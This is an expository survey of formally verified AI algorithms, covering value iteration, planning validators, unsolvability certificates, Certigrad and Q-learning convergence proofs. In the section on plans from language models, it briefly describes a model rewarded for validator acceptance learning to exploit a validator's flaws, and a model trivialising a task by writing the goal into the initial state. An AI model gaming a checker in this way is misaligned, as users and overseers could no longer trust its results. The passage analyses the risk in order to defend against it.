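Benedikt Nordhoff and Peter Lammich proved Dijkstra's algorithm correct in Isabelle. The algorithm finds shortest paths in a graph whose edges have lengths. It keeps a queue of the nodes it has reached, repeatedly removes the nearest one, and checks whether going through that node shortens the route to any neighbour. Its correctness depends on the invariant that when a node leaves the queue, its recorded distance is the true shortest distance. Any other route would have to pass through a node still in the queue, which is at least as far away, and the rest of that route cannot have negative length. If some edges have negative length, this argument no longer holds and the algorithm can fail. Abdulaziz and colleagues print the LEDA library's implementation, which is almost as short as a textbook description.

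A*, a related algorithm common in AI, orders the queue by the distance so far plus an estimate of the distance left. It finds a shortest path if the estimate never exceeds the true distance and the program reconsiders a node whenever it finds a shorter route to it. A correctness theorem for A* therefore has a condition on the estimate, which somebody must prove for each application.

SAT solvers are also search algorithms. IsaSAT, which Mathias Fleury and colleagues developed in Isabelle, uses the method behind most modern solvers. It guesses values for variables and, when a guess leads to a contradiction, adds a condition that rules out the combination responsible. Its theorem guarantees that any assignment it returns satisfies the formula, and that if it reports that no assignment exists, none does. IsaSAT has been slower than the best unverified solvers, which is one reason to prefer Abdulaziz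 and Kurz's approach of using a fast solver with a verified check on its results.

### Value iteration and when to stop it

In games and path problems, a move has a known result. In a Markov decision process, taking action a in state s brings a reward r(s, a) and leads to each possible next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). A policy determines which action to take. Its value in a state is the expected total reward from there on, with a reward i steps ahead multiplied by γ^i. The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, so later rewards count for less.

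The best achievable value, v*, satisfies the Bellman equation:

> v*(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v*(s′) ]

The sum runs over all next states s′. The equation defines v* in terms of itself, and value iteration uses it to compute v*. The algorithm starts with any estimate v, substitutes v into the right-hand side, and takes the result as the next estimate. If L stands for this update, v* is the estimate that L leaves unchanged.

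The method works because L is a contraction, which means that it brings any two estimates closer together:

> ‖L(v) − L(w)‖ ≤ γ · ‖v − w‖

Here ‖v − w‖ is the largest difference between v and w in any state. For a fixed action, the reward is the same on both sides and cancels, leaving γ times an average of the differences between v and w. This average is at most ‖v − w‖, so the two sides differ by at most γ‖v − w‖, and the same bound holds after taking the best action on each side. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, L then has exactly one fixed point, and value iteration converges to it from any starting estimate.

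It never quite arrives, so the program needs a rule for stopping. Suppose that the latest update changed the estimate by less than δ in every state. Later updates would change it by less than γδ, then γ²δ, and so on, which adds up to less than γδ/(1−γ). The current estimate is therefore within that distance of v*. The greedy policy, which picks the action that maximises the right-hand side of the equation, has a value within the same distance of the estimate. It can fall short of the optimum by less than twice this amount, 2γδ/(1−γ). A policy is ε-optimal if its value is within ε of the best in every state, so the program can stop once successive estimates differ by less than

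> ε(1−γ) / (2γ)

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the threshold is 0.01/1.8, or about 0.0056. An example shows why it must be much smaller than ε. With one state, one action and a reward of 1 per step, the true value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. Starting from 0, value iteration produces 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on. Stopping once the change fell below 0.1 would give about 9.11, an error of almost 0.9. The proved rule stops after 51 updates, at about 9.95.

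### Verified solvers for Markov decision processes

Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2023), in *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes*, used Isabelle to prove that value iteration converges and that its stopping rule is correct. They also proved the correctness of several other algorithms, following Martin Puterman's 1994 textbook. The formalization is about 13,000 lines long, and much of the work went into mathematics that a textbook assumes without proof. For example, before rearranging an infinite sum or an integral, they had to show separately that it was well defined.

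Defining a policy's value takes some theory, because a run of the process is an infinite sequence of states and actions, and the policy may choose at random or take the whole history into account. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz built a probability distribution over these sequences with the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, which Johannes Hölzl had already formalised in Isabelle. Earlier formalisations in Isabelle and Coq avoided this step by defining the value as the sum of the expected rewards at each time. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz proved that the two definitions agree. Their construction takes more work, but it gives a specification that readers can compare directly with the textbook's.

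They also proved that every finite MDP has a policy with one fixed action per state that is at least as good as every other policy, including those that choose actions at random or depend on earlier states and actions. A program can therefore search only the fixed-action policies without missing a better one.

While formalizing Gauss-Seidel value iteration, Schäffeler and Abdulaziz found gaps in Puterman's textbook treatment. This variant goes through the states in order and uses each new value immediately, so the update for state 5 already depends on the new values for states 1 to 4. It often needs substantially fewer rounds. But the best action in one state now depends on choices made in earlier ones, and Puterman assumed without proof that a single policy is best in all states at once. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz proved this by adding one state at a time. They also supplied a missing proof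 that the final policy is ε-optimal, for which they had to extract the policy with a Gauss-Seidel step instead of the book's ordinary value iteration step. They did not show that the original version returns bad policies.

Computers usually approximate real numbers with floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each operation. The theorems are about exact real numbers, so the verified programs use ratios of whole numbers instead. These ratios grow longer with every update and slow the program down. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz also generated a floating-point version, but it loses the guarantee because rounding errors can accumulate.

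They tested the programs on 47 problems from the 2018 International Planning Competition, with γ = 0.95, ε = 0.05, and limits of four hours and 4 GB of memory. For comparison they ran PRISM in floating-point mode and Storm in exact mode, two established tools for checking probabilistic systems. The totals across all ten domains are:

| Program | Arithmetic | Formal guarantee | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
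| Verified value iteration | Fractions | Yes | 24 |
| Same algorithm with floating-point numbers | Floating point | No | 41 |
| PRISM, value iteration | Floating point | No | 35 |
| Storm | Exact | No | 29 |
| Unverified value iteration, then the verified program | Both | Yes | 40 |

The performance loss comes mainly from the arithmetic, since the same verified algorithm solves 41 problems with floating-point numbers and 24 with fractions. The comparison with PRISM is less informative because PRISM is a general tool designed for more compact problem descriptions.

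The last row depends on the contraction property. A fast, unverified Rust program does nearly all the updates in floating point and passes its final estimate to the verified program as a starting point. The theorem holds for any starting point, so an error in the Rust program cannot lead to a wrong policy. At worst, the verified program has to do more updates. The interval iteration tool mentioned earlier instead includes a proof about the floating-point arithmetic.

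### When there are too many states to list

All these programs store a value for every state, which becomes impossible as the number of states grows. A network of 20 computers, each working or broken, already has over a million states. A factored MDP describes such a system by its variables. For example, it can give the probability that each computer works at the next step, based on its own condition and its neighbour's. This description is short, but the exact value function may still have no short form.

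Carlos Guestrin and colleagues published an algorithm for this problem in 2003 that approximates the value by a weighted sum of simple functions. For the network, these can be a constant and, for each computer, a function that is 1 if it works and 0 if it is broken. The algorithm repeats three steps. It finds the weights that best fit the current policy, derives a greedy policy from them, and calculates the Bellman error, the largest difference in any state between the approximate value and the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2024), in *Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration*, proved this algorithm correct in Isabelle. If the weights stop changing, the approximate value v satisfies:

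> (1−γ) · ‖v* − v‖ ≤ 2γ · (Bellman error)

With γ = 0.9, the approximation is off by at most 18 times the Bellman error. The user learns this bound only after the run, and no theorem guarantees that it will be small. If the simple functions describe the problem badly, the program will correctly report a large error.

Schäffeler and Abdulaziz changed the published algorithm in three places:

- To compare an action with the default action, the original looked at too few variables. It left out some that affect what the default action does, which they take to be an oversight.
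- The original could generate constraints that set a variable to minus infinity, which the solvers they used do not accept. They proved that the program can leave these constraints out.
- The algorithm builds its constraints in separate groups, each with its own auxiliary variables. If two groups used the same name for different variables, they would interfere with each other. The original paper does not discuss this, and the verified version adds a tag to every name.

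Such changes are typical of formalisation. A careful programmer might have handled the variable names correctly without explaining how, but the proof could not be completed until somebody had stated how to handle them.

Finding the weights requires solving a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz used an unverified solver, SoPlex, and verified a program that checks its solutions. They again needed exact fractions, and the checker ran faster when they stopped reducing the fractions to lowest terms.

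They tested the program on computers connected in a ring. With 19 computers (about half a million states and 20 actions), it ran for 92 seconds, including 30 in the solver SoPlex, and checked a linear program with nearly 80,000 constraints. SoPlex could not find an exact solution for larger rings. They tested only this kind of network, so it is unclear how the program would perform on less regular problems. About two-thirds of the development's 20,000 lines concern generating executable code rather than the mathematics.

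### What formalising revealed about planning algorithms

Abdulaziz, Gretton and Norrish (2019), in *A Verified Compositional Algorithm for AI Planning*, used the prover HOL4 to verify a planning algorithm they had published four years earlier. The algorithm exploits repetition within a problem. If a robot has to carry 20 identical packages from one room to another, the algorithm plans for one package, requires the robot to return empty-handed, and repeats the plan for each package. Breadth-first search solves the single-package problem by expanding only 6 states, whereas a leading planner that exploits the same symmetry differently expanded about 60,000 states for all 20.

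The proof attempt uncovered a bug. In the formal model, an action whose precondition is false has no effect, so a plan may contain useless actions. Suppose a plan includes "sound the alarm", which works only when the power is on, followed by "switch on the power", and the goal requires the power on and the alarm silent. The first time through, the power is off, so the alarm stays silent. When the algorithm repeats the plan for the next package, the power is already on, so the alarm sounds and the combined plan fails. The corrected algorithm removes actions with false preconditions before it repeats the plan, which adds almost nothing to the running time.

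Tests on thousands of benchmark problems could not expose this faulty assumption, because the planner that the researchers used never produced useless actions. The fault had caused no practical harm, but it might have surfaced only after somebody switched to another planner. Formalising also made the result more general. The proof does not depend on variables being true or false, or on the number of states being finite, so the theorem extends to problems with numerical variables and infinitely many states.

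The project extended a HOL4 library that the same researchers had built to verify algorithms that bound plan length. A SAT-based planner that uses such a bound as its horizon can show that a problem has no plan. Counting states gives a valid bound, but it is usually too large to be useful. For example, ten independent switches have 1,024 joint settings, so counting gives a bound of 1,023 actions, although ten are always enough. A compositional algorithm can find smaller bounds by analysing parts of the problem and combining the results. While verifying these algorithms, the researchers also found mistakes in their own and other people's work.

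Provers can also help with the speed of search. A heuristic gives each state a number that indicates how far it is from the goal, and a planner tries to reduce that number. Abdulaziz, Pommerening and Corrêa, in *Mechanically Proving Guarantees of Generalized Heuristics*, studied a heuristic that a program had learned from examples of Miconic, a planning domain in which a lift takes passengers to their floors. It assigns points to each passenger and adds them up:

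| Passenger's situation | Points |
|---|---|
| Waiting, lift on another floor | 5 |
| Waiting, lift on the same floor | 4 |
| In the lift, not at the destination | 3 |
| In the lift, at the destination | 2 |
| Delivered | 1 |

For a single passenger, the total falls from 5 to 1 in four actions: the lift arrives, the passenger boards, the lift travels to the destination and the passenger gets out. With several passengers, it is less obvious that the total can always fall, since the lift could move towards one waiting passenger and away from another. The theorem is that in every unsolved state from which the goal is reachable, some action lowers the total by at least 1. The proof chooses the action case by case so that no passenger's situation gets worse. A planner that follows the heuristic therefore never has to backtrack, and it needs at most 4n actions for n passengers.

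Examples had suggested that the heuristic worked, and the theorem extends this to every number of passengers and floors. However, the published proof is incomplete because it relies on ten invariants that the researchers had stated but not yet proved, such as that a delivered passenger is no longer in the lift. They expected little difficulty in proving them, which seems reasonable for such simple facts. The method also requires a learned function that people can read and divide into cases, which is possible with five weights that have plain meanings but generally not with the parameters of a neural network.

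### Optimal for the given model

In the theorems about Markov decision processes, "optimal" means optimal for the transition probabilities and rewards that the program receives. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 if it gets through a shortcut and nothing if it gets stuck, or 8 for certain if it goes the long way. If the input gives the shortcut a 90% chance of success, its expected reward is 9, and the optimal policy takes it. If the real chance is 70%, the expected reward is 7 and the robot should go the long way, but the theorem still holds because the policy is optimal for the 90% given in the input.

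Small errors in the input can matter as much as the tolerance that the proof controls. If every reward is wrong by up to 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the value of a policy can be wrong by 0.01 + 0.009 + 0.0081 + ... = 0.1, which equals ε in the earlier example. The program that reads the problem file is also unverified, as it is in the plan validators.

Optimality is also measured on average, so a policy that can cause a disaster may be optimal if the disaster is rare enough or its penalty in the reward function is too small. An engineer who wants to rule out the disaster altogether has to state that as a separate requirement. All these solvers are given the probabilities, whereas a reinforcement-learning program has to learn from sampled experience, so proving that it converges requires different theorems.

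## Checking each answer instead of proving the planner

In Schäffeler and Abdulaziz's tests on Markov decision processes, the best results with a guarantee came from an unverified program that did most of the work and a verified program that finished it. Certified computation takes this division of labour further. A large, fast, unverified program finds an answer and outputs a certificate, which is data showing why the answer is right. A much smaller program, the checker, tests the certificate, and only the checker needs a proof. Its theorem has the form:

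> If the checker accepts answer A with certificate C for problem P, then A is right for P.

The theorem holds regardless of how A and C were produced. Abdulaziz and Kurz credit Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher with pioneering the approach in the LEDA library. LEDA's matching checker was missing a test, which showed that even a simple checker is worth verifying.

### Why "no plan exists" is harder to certify

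A validator can check a plan by running it, so the plan is its own certificate. An answer of "no plan exists" is a claim about every possible sequence of actions, so running one sequence can't confirm it.

Complexity theory explains why this difference is hard to remove. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that is quick to check and short, meaning that its length grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. PSPACE is the class of questions that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. Whether a classical planning problem has a plan is one of the hardest questions in PSPACE. Whether it has no plan is equally hard, since a program can answer either question by swapping "yes" and "no" in its answer to the other. If every unsolvable problem had such a certificate, the second question would belong to NP,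 and so would every other question in PSPACE. Abdulaziz and Kurz therefore note that short certificates of unsolvability cannot exist in general unless NP = PSPACE, which most computer scientists consider unlikely but nobody has disproved.

Plans for practical problems are usually short, whereas a straightforward certificate of unsolvability tends to be enormous even for a problem of moderate size. In the worst case, plans can be enormous too. For example, if the actions on twenty switches only allow counting upwards in binary, getting from all off to all on takes 1,048,575 actions.

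### A refutation in two steps

SAT solvers already produce certificates for negative answers. Take these four clauses, where ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not":

1. x ∨ y
2. x ∨ ¬y
3. ¬x ∨ y
4. ¬x ∨ ¬y

No assignment makes all four true. A solver can show this by adding two lines, each with hints that tell the checker which earlier clauses to use:

| New line | Clause | Hints |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | x | 1, 2 |
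| 6 | contradiction | 5, 3, 4 |

To check line 5, the checker assumes that x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, and clause 2 forces y to be false. This is a contradiction, so x must be true. For line 6, the checker assumes nothing. Line 5 makes x true, so clause 3 forces y to be true and clause 4 forces y to be false. This contradiction follows from the clauses alone, so no assignment satisfies them.

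The hints save the checker from searching possibly millions of clauses for the few it needs. A wrong hint cannot make it accept an invalid line. If line 5 had only clause 1 as its hint, the checker would find that y must be true, reach no contradiction and reject the certificate. The proof of the checker rests only on the fact that every line it accepts follows from the lines before it.

Such a refutation, together with the completeness theorem for Abdulaziz and Kurz's encoding, certifies that no plan fits within the horizon. Refutations can be very long. For a formula stating that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with one pigeon per hole, the length of the shortest refutation made of steps like these grows exponentially with n.

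### Sets of states with no way out

A refutation of one formula covers only one horizon. To rule out plans of every length, a certificate can describe a set of states that the planner can never leave. The checker has to confirm that:

- the initial state is in the set;
- no goal state is in the set;
- every action that is enabled in a state of the set leads to a state of the set.

By induction, every sequence of actions stays inside the set, so none reaches the goal.

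Suppose a robot in a hall must get into an office, but the door is locked and the key is inside. The hall also has 20 lamps that the robot can switch on and off. It can therefore reach over a million states, one for each combination of lamps, but a short description covers them all: the robot is not in the office, it does not have the key, and the door is locked. Switching a lamp changes none of these facts. The robot can't take the key because it is not in the office, can't unlock the door without the key, and can't enter the office while the door is locked. The checker can therefore verify the third condition by examining each action, without listing the states.

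In 2017, Salomé Eriksson, Gabriele Röger and Malte Helmert introduced unsolvability certificates and checkers for planners that search through states, according to Abdulaziz and Kurz. Eriksson and Helmert later did the same for a SAT-based search method. The main difficulty is choosing a form of description compact enough to be practical and easy to check. If the certificate could use any logical formula, checking the third condition would itself require solving a hard SAT problem. According to Wang and Abdulaziz, the certificates of Eriksson and colleagues can be short for large classes of classical planning problems.

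A claim that a plan is optimal combines both difficulties. The plan shows that its cost is achievable, but a proof of optimality must also show that no cheaper plan exists. One way is to assign each state a number, with 0 at the goal, so that no action lowers the number by more than the action costs. Every plan then costs at least the initial state's number. In the earlier example of a robot and a closed but unlocked door, the initial state gets 2, the state with the door open gets 1, and the state with the robot in the office gets 0. *Open* and *move* each cost 1 and lower the number by 1, so every plan needs at least two actions, and [open, move] is optimal.

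Larger problems have too many states for a list of numbers. With proof logging, the planner instead records its reasoning as it searches, including why each state it abandons cannot lead to a better plan. Much of that reasoning depends on the heuristic, so the log must also justify the heuristic's estimates. If the planner abandoned a state because of a wrong estimate, the log would contain a step the checker could not confirm.

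### From timed plans to automata

Planners for actions that take time are too complicated for their developers to add compact certificates easily. Wang and Abdulaziz avoid changing the planner by translating the planning problem into another kind of problem, for which a model checker that produces certificates already exists. The certificate is only valid for the original problem if the translation is correct, so they proved the translation correct in Isabelle.

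The target is a network of timed automata. A timed automaton is a diagram of locations and transitions with clocks that all run at the same speed. A transition can test a clock or reset it to zero. Automata in a network can share variables.

Wang and Abdulaziz return to the dark cellar, now with three fuses and a single match. The repairs need more than 6 seconds and the match burns for only 5, so no plan exists. The translation turns every action into an automaton with four locations: inactive, starting, running and ending. No time can pass while an automaton is in the starting or ending location. When a repair starts, its automaton checks that the hand is free and marks it as busy. Before moving to the running location, it checks that there is light and adds 1 to a counter of actions that depend on the light. The match's automaton can put the light out only when this counter is 0. Another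 automaton moves to a goal location once all fuses are mended and no action is still running, so the match cannot burn past its 5 seconds.

Even this small example would be tedious to inspect manually. Keeping the three repairs from using the hand at the same instant alone takes 27 clock constraints. The order of transitions also matters. If a repair ends at the moment the match goes out, the two events are simultaneous in the plan, but the network performs them one after the other. The repair has to lower the counter first, or the match's automaton would be stuck.

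The main theorem is that if the planning problem has a valid plan, the network has a run that reaches the goal location, so if the goal location is unreachable, there is no plan. The converse need not hold, which allows the network to be simpler. For example, if a robot's battery must stay above some level throughout a trip, the network checks the level only at the start and end. It may therefore allow a run whose corresponding plan is invalid because the battery dips too low on the way. As a result, the tool may fail to certify an unsolvable problem, but it cannot certify a solvable one as unsolvable.

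The model checker requires every variable to have a finite range, so the translation works out a range for each number. For example, if a cellar has 3 spare fuses and a repair can use one only when some are left, the number of spare fuses stays between 0 and 3. A range that was too narrow would exclude valid plans and could lead to a solvable problem being reported as unsolvable, so Wang and Abdulaziz also proved the ranges correct. If the program cannot find a finite range, it gives no verdict.

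After the translation, an unverified model checker called TChecker explores the network and outputs a certificate. Simon Wimmer and Joshua von Mutius had already verified a checker for such certificates in Isabelle. The certificate is again a set of states that no transition leaves, but each entry also describes a range of clock values. The checker compares the certificate with the network still in memory, so the guarantee holds even if TChecker misreads its input file.

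*Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (Wang and Abdulaziz, 2025), a short workshop paper, gave a proof of the translation but no program that could run it. The later version runs, handles numbers and has about 43,000 lines of Isabelle. AI agents produced almost all of the numeric part. The trusted base still includes the parser and an unverified grounder, the program that fills in the action schemas. If the grounder missed an action, the checker could accept a correct certificate for a problem harder than the user's.

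### How often a certificate arrives

Wang and Abdulaziz ran the whole system on 397 unsolvable problems, with limits of 30 minutes and 48 GiB of memory per problem. The problems come from benchmark domains used in *Deciding Unsolvability in Temporal Planning under Action Non-Self-Overlapping* (2022) by Panjkovic, Micheli and Cimatti, who had developed two unverified methods for detecting unsolvability. For comparison, Wang and Abdulaziz ran two unverified planners, TAMER and OPTIC, and two unverified model checkers, nuXmv and UPPAAL, on translations that TAMER produced. The table shows how many problems each reported as unsolvable. TAMER's figure is for the better of two search algorithms, since the other detected only 2 unsolvable problems.

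| Domain | Problems | Verified system | TAMER | OPTIC | nuXmv | UPPAAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MatchCellar (mending fuses) | 9 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| SYNC (starting and ending jobs together) | 8 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| PAINTER (treatments in a fixed order) | 12 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| MAJSP-1 (robots carrying pallets) | 128 | 0 | 12 | 1 | 22 | 1 |
| MAJSP-2 (the same, with less battery) | 240 | 68 | 88 | 100 | 112 | 54 |
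| Total | 397 | 75 | 112 | 106 | 146 | 66 |

The verified system ran out of time on 176 problems and out of memory on 135. It reached no verdict on another 11 because TChecker could not work out limits for the clocks. It certified 75, slightly more than UPPAAL reported and about half as many as nuXmv. One domain accounts for 68 of the 75. In the other four domains together, the verified system certified 7 of 157 problems and nuXmv reported 34.

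A verified program has checked the evidence for each of the 75 answers, whereas users of the other tools have to trust the tool. The experiment measures how much certification reduces the number of problems a tool can show to be unsolvable. Since every problem in the set is unsolvable, it could not reveal how often the unverified tools would wrongly call a solvable problem unsolvable, and so how many errors certification would catch.

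Running times rise steeply. The cellar problem with one match and three fuses took 0.29 seconds from start to finish, and the next problem took 0.55 seconds. The one after that took 427 seconds and produced an 835 MB certificate. TChecker's search took only 140 seconds of that, so dealing with the certificate took longer than finding the answer. The verified translation usually needed a negligible share of the time and memory, which suggests that making it faster would help little.

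An invariant might be a more useful certificate because it can be far smaller than a list of states. An invariant is a condition that holds in every reachable state and excludes the goal. When nuXmv succeeds, it finds one without exploring the states one by one. This worked especially well for the robots, where unsolvability depends on the relation between battery level and distance. It worked badly in the cellar, where the problem is unsolvable because each match lasts for two repairs and there are more than twice as many fuses as matches. nuXmv had trouble finding that relation. Using invariants as certificates here would require a verified checker for invariants of this form.

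### What a checker cannot promise

A checker guarantees that the answers it accepts are right, but it does not guarantee that an answer will come, and an answer it rejects may still be right. The solver may crash, run forever, or find the right answer but fail to justify it in a form that the checker supports. The last of these happened with one SYNC problem in Wang and Abdulaziz's tests. TChecker ran out of time with its usual search method. With a method that groups states more aggressively, it correctly found the problem unsolvable in 242 seconds, but the verified checker rejected the result because it does not support that kind of certificate.

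Abdulaziz and Kurz consider this the main advantage of verifying a whole program, since a proof can also cover completeness. A complete program can still run out of memory, as their encoder often did, so completeness does not guarantee an answer by a deadline either. But a completeness proof does rule out some faults that a checker cannot, such as a programming error in the search that makes a solver wrongly return "no plan" for certain problems until somebody fixes it.

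In his dissertation, Wimmer took both approaches for timed automata. He verified an entire model checker, Munta, and then derived from it a checker for other tools' certificates. He describes Munta's performance as reasonable. But Wang and Abdulaziz think it is most likely infeasible to verify a solver that performs as well as the best unverified ones, because those rely on so many optimisations. Every new optimisation in a verified solver also needs a new proof, while the developers of an unverified solver can change anything as long as its certificates keep the same format.

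Certificates are the better choice when the best solvers are complicated and change quickly, and when the user can tolerate an occasional "don't know". A verified program is better for parts that are not a bottleneck or whose errors no certificate would expose. The systems for SAT-based and temporal planning use a verified program for the translation and certificates for the search.

### Plans from language models

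This design also suits planners that nobody could hope to verify. No specification relates a language model's parameters to correct plans, and its developers cannot prove that its next plan will work. Even without that proof, a plan that a verified validator accepts has the same guarantee as an accepted plan from Fast Downward. Abdulaziz and Koller's validator can provide this guarantee for plans whose actions take time.

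The model can also try again after a rejection. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, the probability of getting a valid plan within five attempts would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that misunderstands a problem is likely to repeat the mistake, but feedback on which action failed and why can help it correct the plan. The success rate affects how long the user waits and whether a plan arrives at all, but not whether an accepted plan is valid.

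But the validator's soundness matters more when a model can make repeated attempts. Suppose a problem has no solution and a faulty validator accepts 1% of wrong plans. A conventional planner that submitted one plan would rarely get a wrong one accepted, but a model that submitted 100 independent wrong plans would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted. A model rewarded during training for every plan that VAL accepts could also learn to exploit VAL's confusion of certain facts if it came across it. A validator with a soundness proof prevents such exploits, at least in the part of the program that the proof covers.

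A validator can also check plans found with learned heuristics. Ordinarily, a heuristic only determines which states the planner examines first, so a bad one slows the search but the validator still checks the result. The risk is greater when the planner uses the heuristic to discard states. If it overestimates the distance to the goal, A* may return a plan that is valid but not optimal. If it marks a solvable state as a dead end, the planner may conclude that no plan exists. The validator cannot detect either mistake, so claims of optimality or unsolvability need their own certificates.

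A checker cannot treat a language model's bare statement that a problem is unsolvable as evidence. But the model could describe a set of states that no action leads out of, such as "the robot is not in the office, it does not have the key, and the door is locked". Although finding a good description takes insight, testing it is routine if it is in a suitable form. A wrong description would waste only the time taken to reject it.

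### When the model also writes the problem

A model that supplies only the plan cannot weaken the guarantee if people wrote and reviewed the PDDL file. But if the model also writes the file, it can make mistakes in the problem description that neither a validator nor a certificate checker will detect.

A model may omit a real obstacle, such as the lock on a door, or add a requirement that does not exist. If it requires a key for a door that is never locked, a solvable task can become unsolvable in the model. A planner may then produce a correct certificate that no plan exists, and the user may give up on a task that was possible. This error can be harder to notice than an omission, because nobody carries out a plan that could reveal it.

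An error-prone or badly trained model could even make the task trivial by listing the goal among the facts true at the start. The empty plan would then be valid, and a verified validator would have to accept it. The specification is too weak, as with the sorting function that always returns an empty list.

Restricting what the model writes reduces the risk. Engineers can write the action schemas once and review them, so that the model supplies only the objects, the initial facts and the goal of each new problem. They can also test a generated file against plans they know to be good or bad. If the file omits the lock, a plan to walk through the locked door would pass the check. Testing that plan would expose the omission, but only if somebody had thought of the lock when choosing the tests.

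## What proofs about training algorithms guarantee

Most tasks that learned models perform, such as recognising a pedestrian, lack the kind of exact definition that a valid plan has. Some researchers have therefore proved theorems about the training algorithm instead, since it is an ordinary program with an exact mathematical description.

A training algorithm A takes data D and produces a model, the function f = A(D). A theorem about training typically has the form "for all data D that meet certain conditions, A(D) has property P". Safety depends on what f does with the inputs it receives in use, so the theorem supports a safety claim only to the extent that P constrains f's behavior on those inputs. The properties researchers have proved so far fall far short of safety requirements such as "never hits a pedestrian".

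A training algorithm could in principle be proved to return only networks that meet a safety condition, if it tested every candidate network and returned only those that provably met the condition. But the guarantee would come from testing the finished network, not from the training. Existing theorems about training instead concern the gradients it uses, the values it converges to, the average error of its result, or the meaning of its loss function.

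### Correct gradients

Most neural networks learn by gradient descent. A loss function measures how badly the network does on the training data, and its gradient is the list of its derivatives with respect to each parameter. The training program repeatedly adjusts the parameters by a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss.

Errors in gradient code are hard to notice because training can go badly for many other reasons, such as noisy data or a poor choice of model. *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (Selsam, Liang and Dill, 2017) mentions a model whose loss kept diverging in the middle of training in Theano, a library then almost ten years old. Theano's developers agreed that the cause was most likely a programming error only after various experiments and comparisons with other systems.

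Selsam and colleagues wrote a training system called Certigrad in Lean and proved its gradients correct. They introduce the method with the softplus function, ln(1 + e^x). Suppose that a programmer enters its derivative as 1/(1 + e^x). When the programmer tries to prove this correct, Lean applies the rules of differentiation and leaves the goal

> 1/(1 + e^x) = e^x/(1 + e^x)

This is false for every x except 0, so the proof fails. The right-hand side is the correct derivative, so the failed proof also shows how to fix the error.

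Certigrad handles models that make random choices, and a single run of such a model gives only an estimate of the gradient. The main theorem is that the estimate is unbiased:

> average of the computed gradients = gradient of the average loss

Both averages are over the random choices. The theorem requires, among other things, certain functions to be differentiable and certain integrals to exist. Selsam and colleagues wrote a program that proves these conditions for particular models, and used it on a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and generate similar ones. On handwritten digits, Certigrad trained this network as well as TensorFlow did and took 7% longer per pass through the data.

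The theorem concerns exact real numbers, but the program uses floating-point numbers and relies on Eigen, an unverified C++ library, for matrix arithmetic. Selsam and colleagues acknowledge both gaps. Even without these gaps, an unbiased estimate can be inaccurate. For example, a program that returned 101 half the time and −99 the other half would give an unbiased estimate of 1. The theorem also does not show that training will reach a low loss, or that a network with a low loss will be useful. The gradients would still be correct if the labels "dog" and "wolf" were swapped throughout the data.

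*TorchLean* (2026) describes a more recent Lean framework for programming networks in the style of PyTorch, a widely used library. The framework translates each network into a graph with an exact meaning, and uses that same graph to run, differentiate and verify the network. Without a shared graph, a verification tool might certify a slightly different network from the one that runs, for example one that pads the edges of an image differently.

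### Convergence of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards instead of labelled examples. Researchers on safe reinforcement learning had developed ways to constrain what the learner may do, but they assumed that the learning algorithm itself was implemented correctly. In *CertRL*, Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues (2020) began to close this gap by proving in Coq that value iteration and a related algorithm, policy iteration, converge to the best policy for a finite Markov decision process. Policy iteration calculates the value of the current policy, switches every state to the action that is best according to those values, and repeats. A switch never makes the policy worse and there are only finitely many policies, so the algorithm eventually stops.

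One example is a turtle on a grid of 25 squares. It receives 1 point for a star, 2 for reaching the green square and −10 for entering a red square. A quarter of the time, it moves opposite to the direction it chose. The policy is guaranteed to be optimal only for these numbers. If the designer typed 10 instead of −10, the optimal policy would steer the turtle towards the red squares.

CertRL's algorithms receive the transition probabilities as input, as the exact solvers in Isabelle do. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, classes such work as dynamic programming, because the algorithms involve no randomness, and uses Lean to verify two algorithms that learn from random experience. The better known is Q-learning. For each state s and action a, it stores a number q(s, a), which estimates the total discounted reward from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards.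 When the program takes action a, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it makes the update

> q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max over b of q(s′, b) − q(s, a) ]

The step size α determines how far the estimate moves. Suppose q(s, a) is 4, the reward is 1, the best estimate in the next state is 5, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1. Adding the reward to the discounted estimate gives a new target of 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, so q(s, a) moves a tenth of the way there, from 4 to 4.15.

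Zhang proved that the estimates converge to the true optimal values with probability 1, under these conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and the program stores a separate number for each pair.
- One fixed policy chooses the actions throughout learning.
- Under that policy, the process can get from any state-action pair to any other, and it does not return to a pair only at multiples of some fixed interval.
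- The step size at time t is 1/(t + 2)^ν, for some ν strictly between 2/3 and 1.

The third condition ensures that the program tries every action in every state infinitely often. The fourth makes the steps shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, so the estimates can move any distance. It also makes them shrink fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite, so the effect of the noise fades. The limit of 2/3 comes from the proof technique.

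Mark Chevallier formalised a more general convergence theorem in Isabelle in 2024 and thought a proof for Q-learning was very close. Zhang disagrees, because a proof for this version of the algorithm still had to show that the step sizes at each state-action pair add up to infinity. This is true under moderate assumptions but hard to formalise, because it requires a theory of probability over infinite sequences of states.

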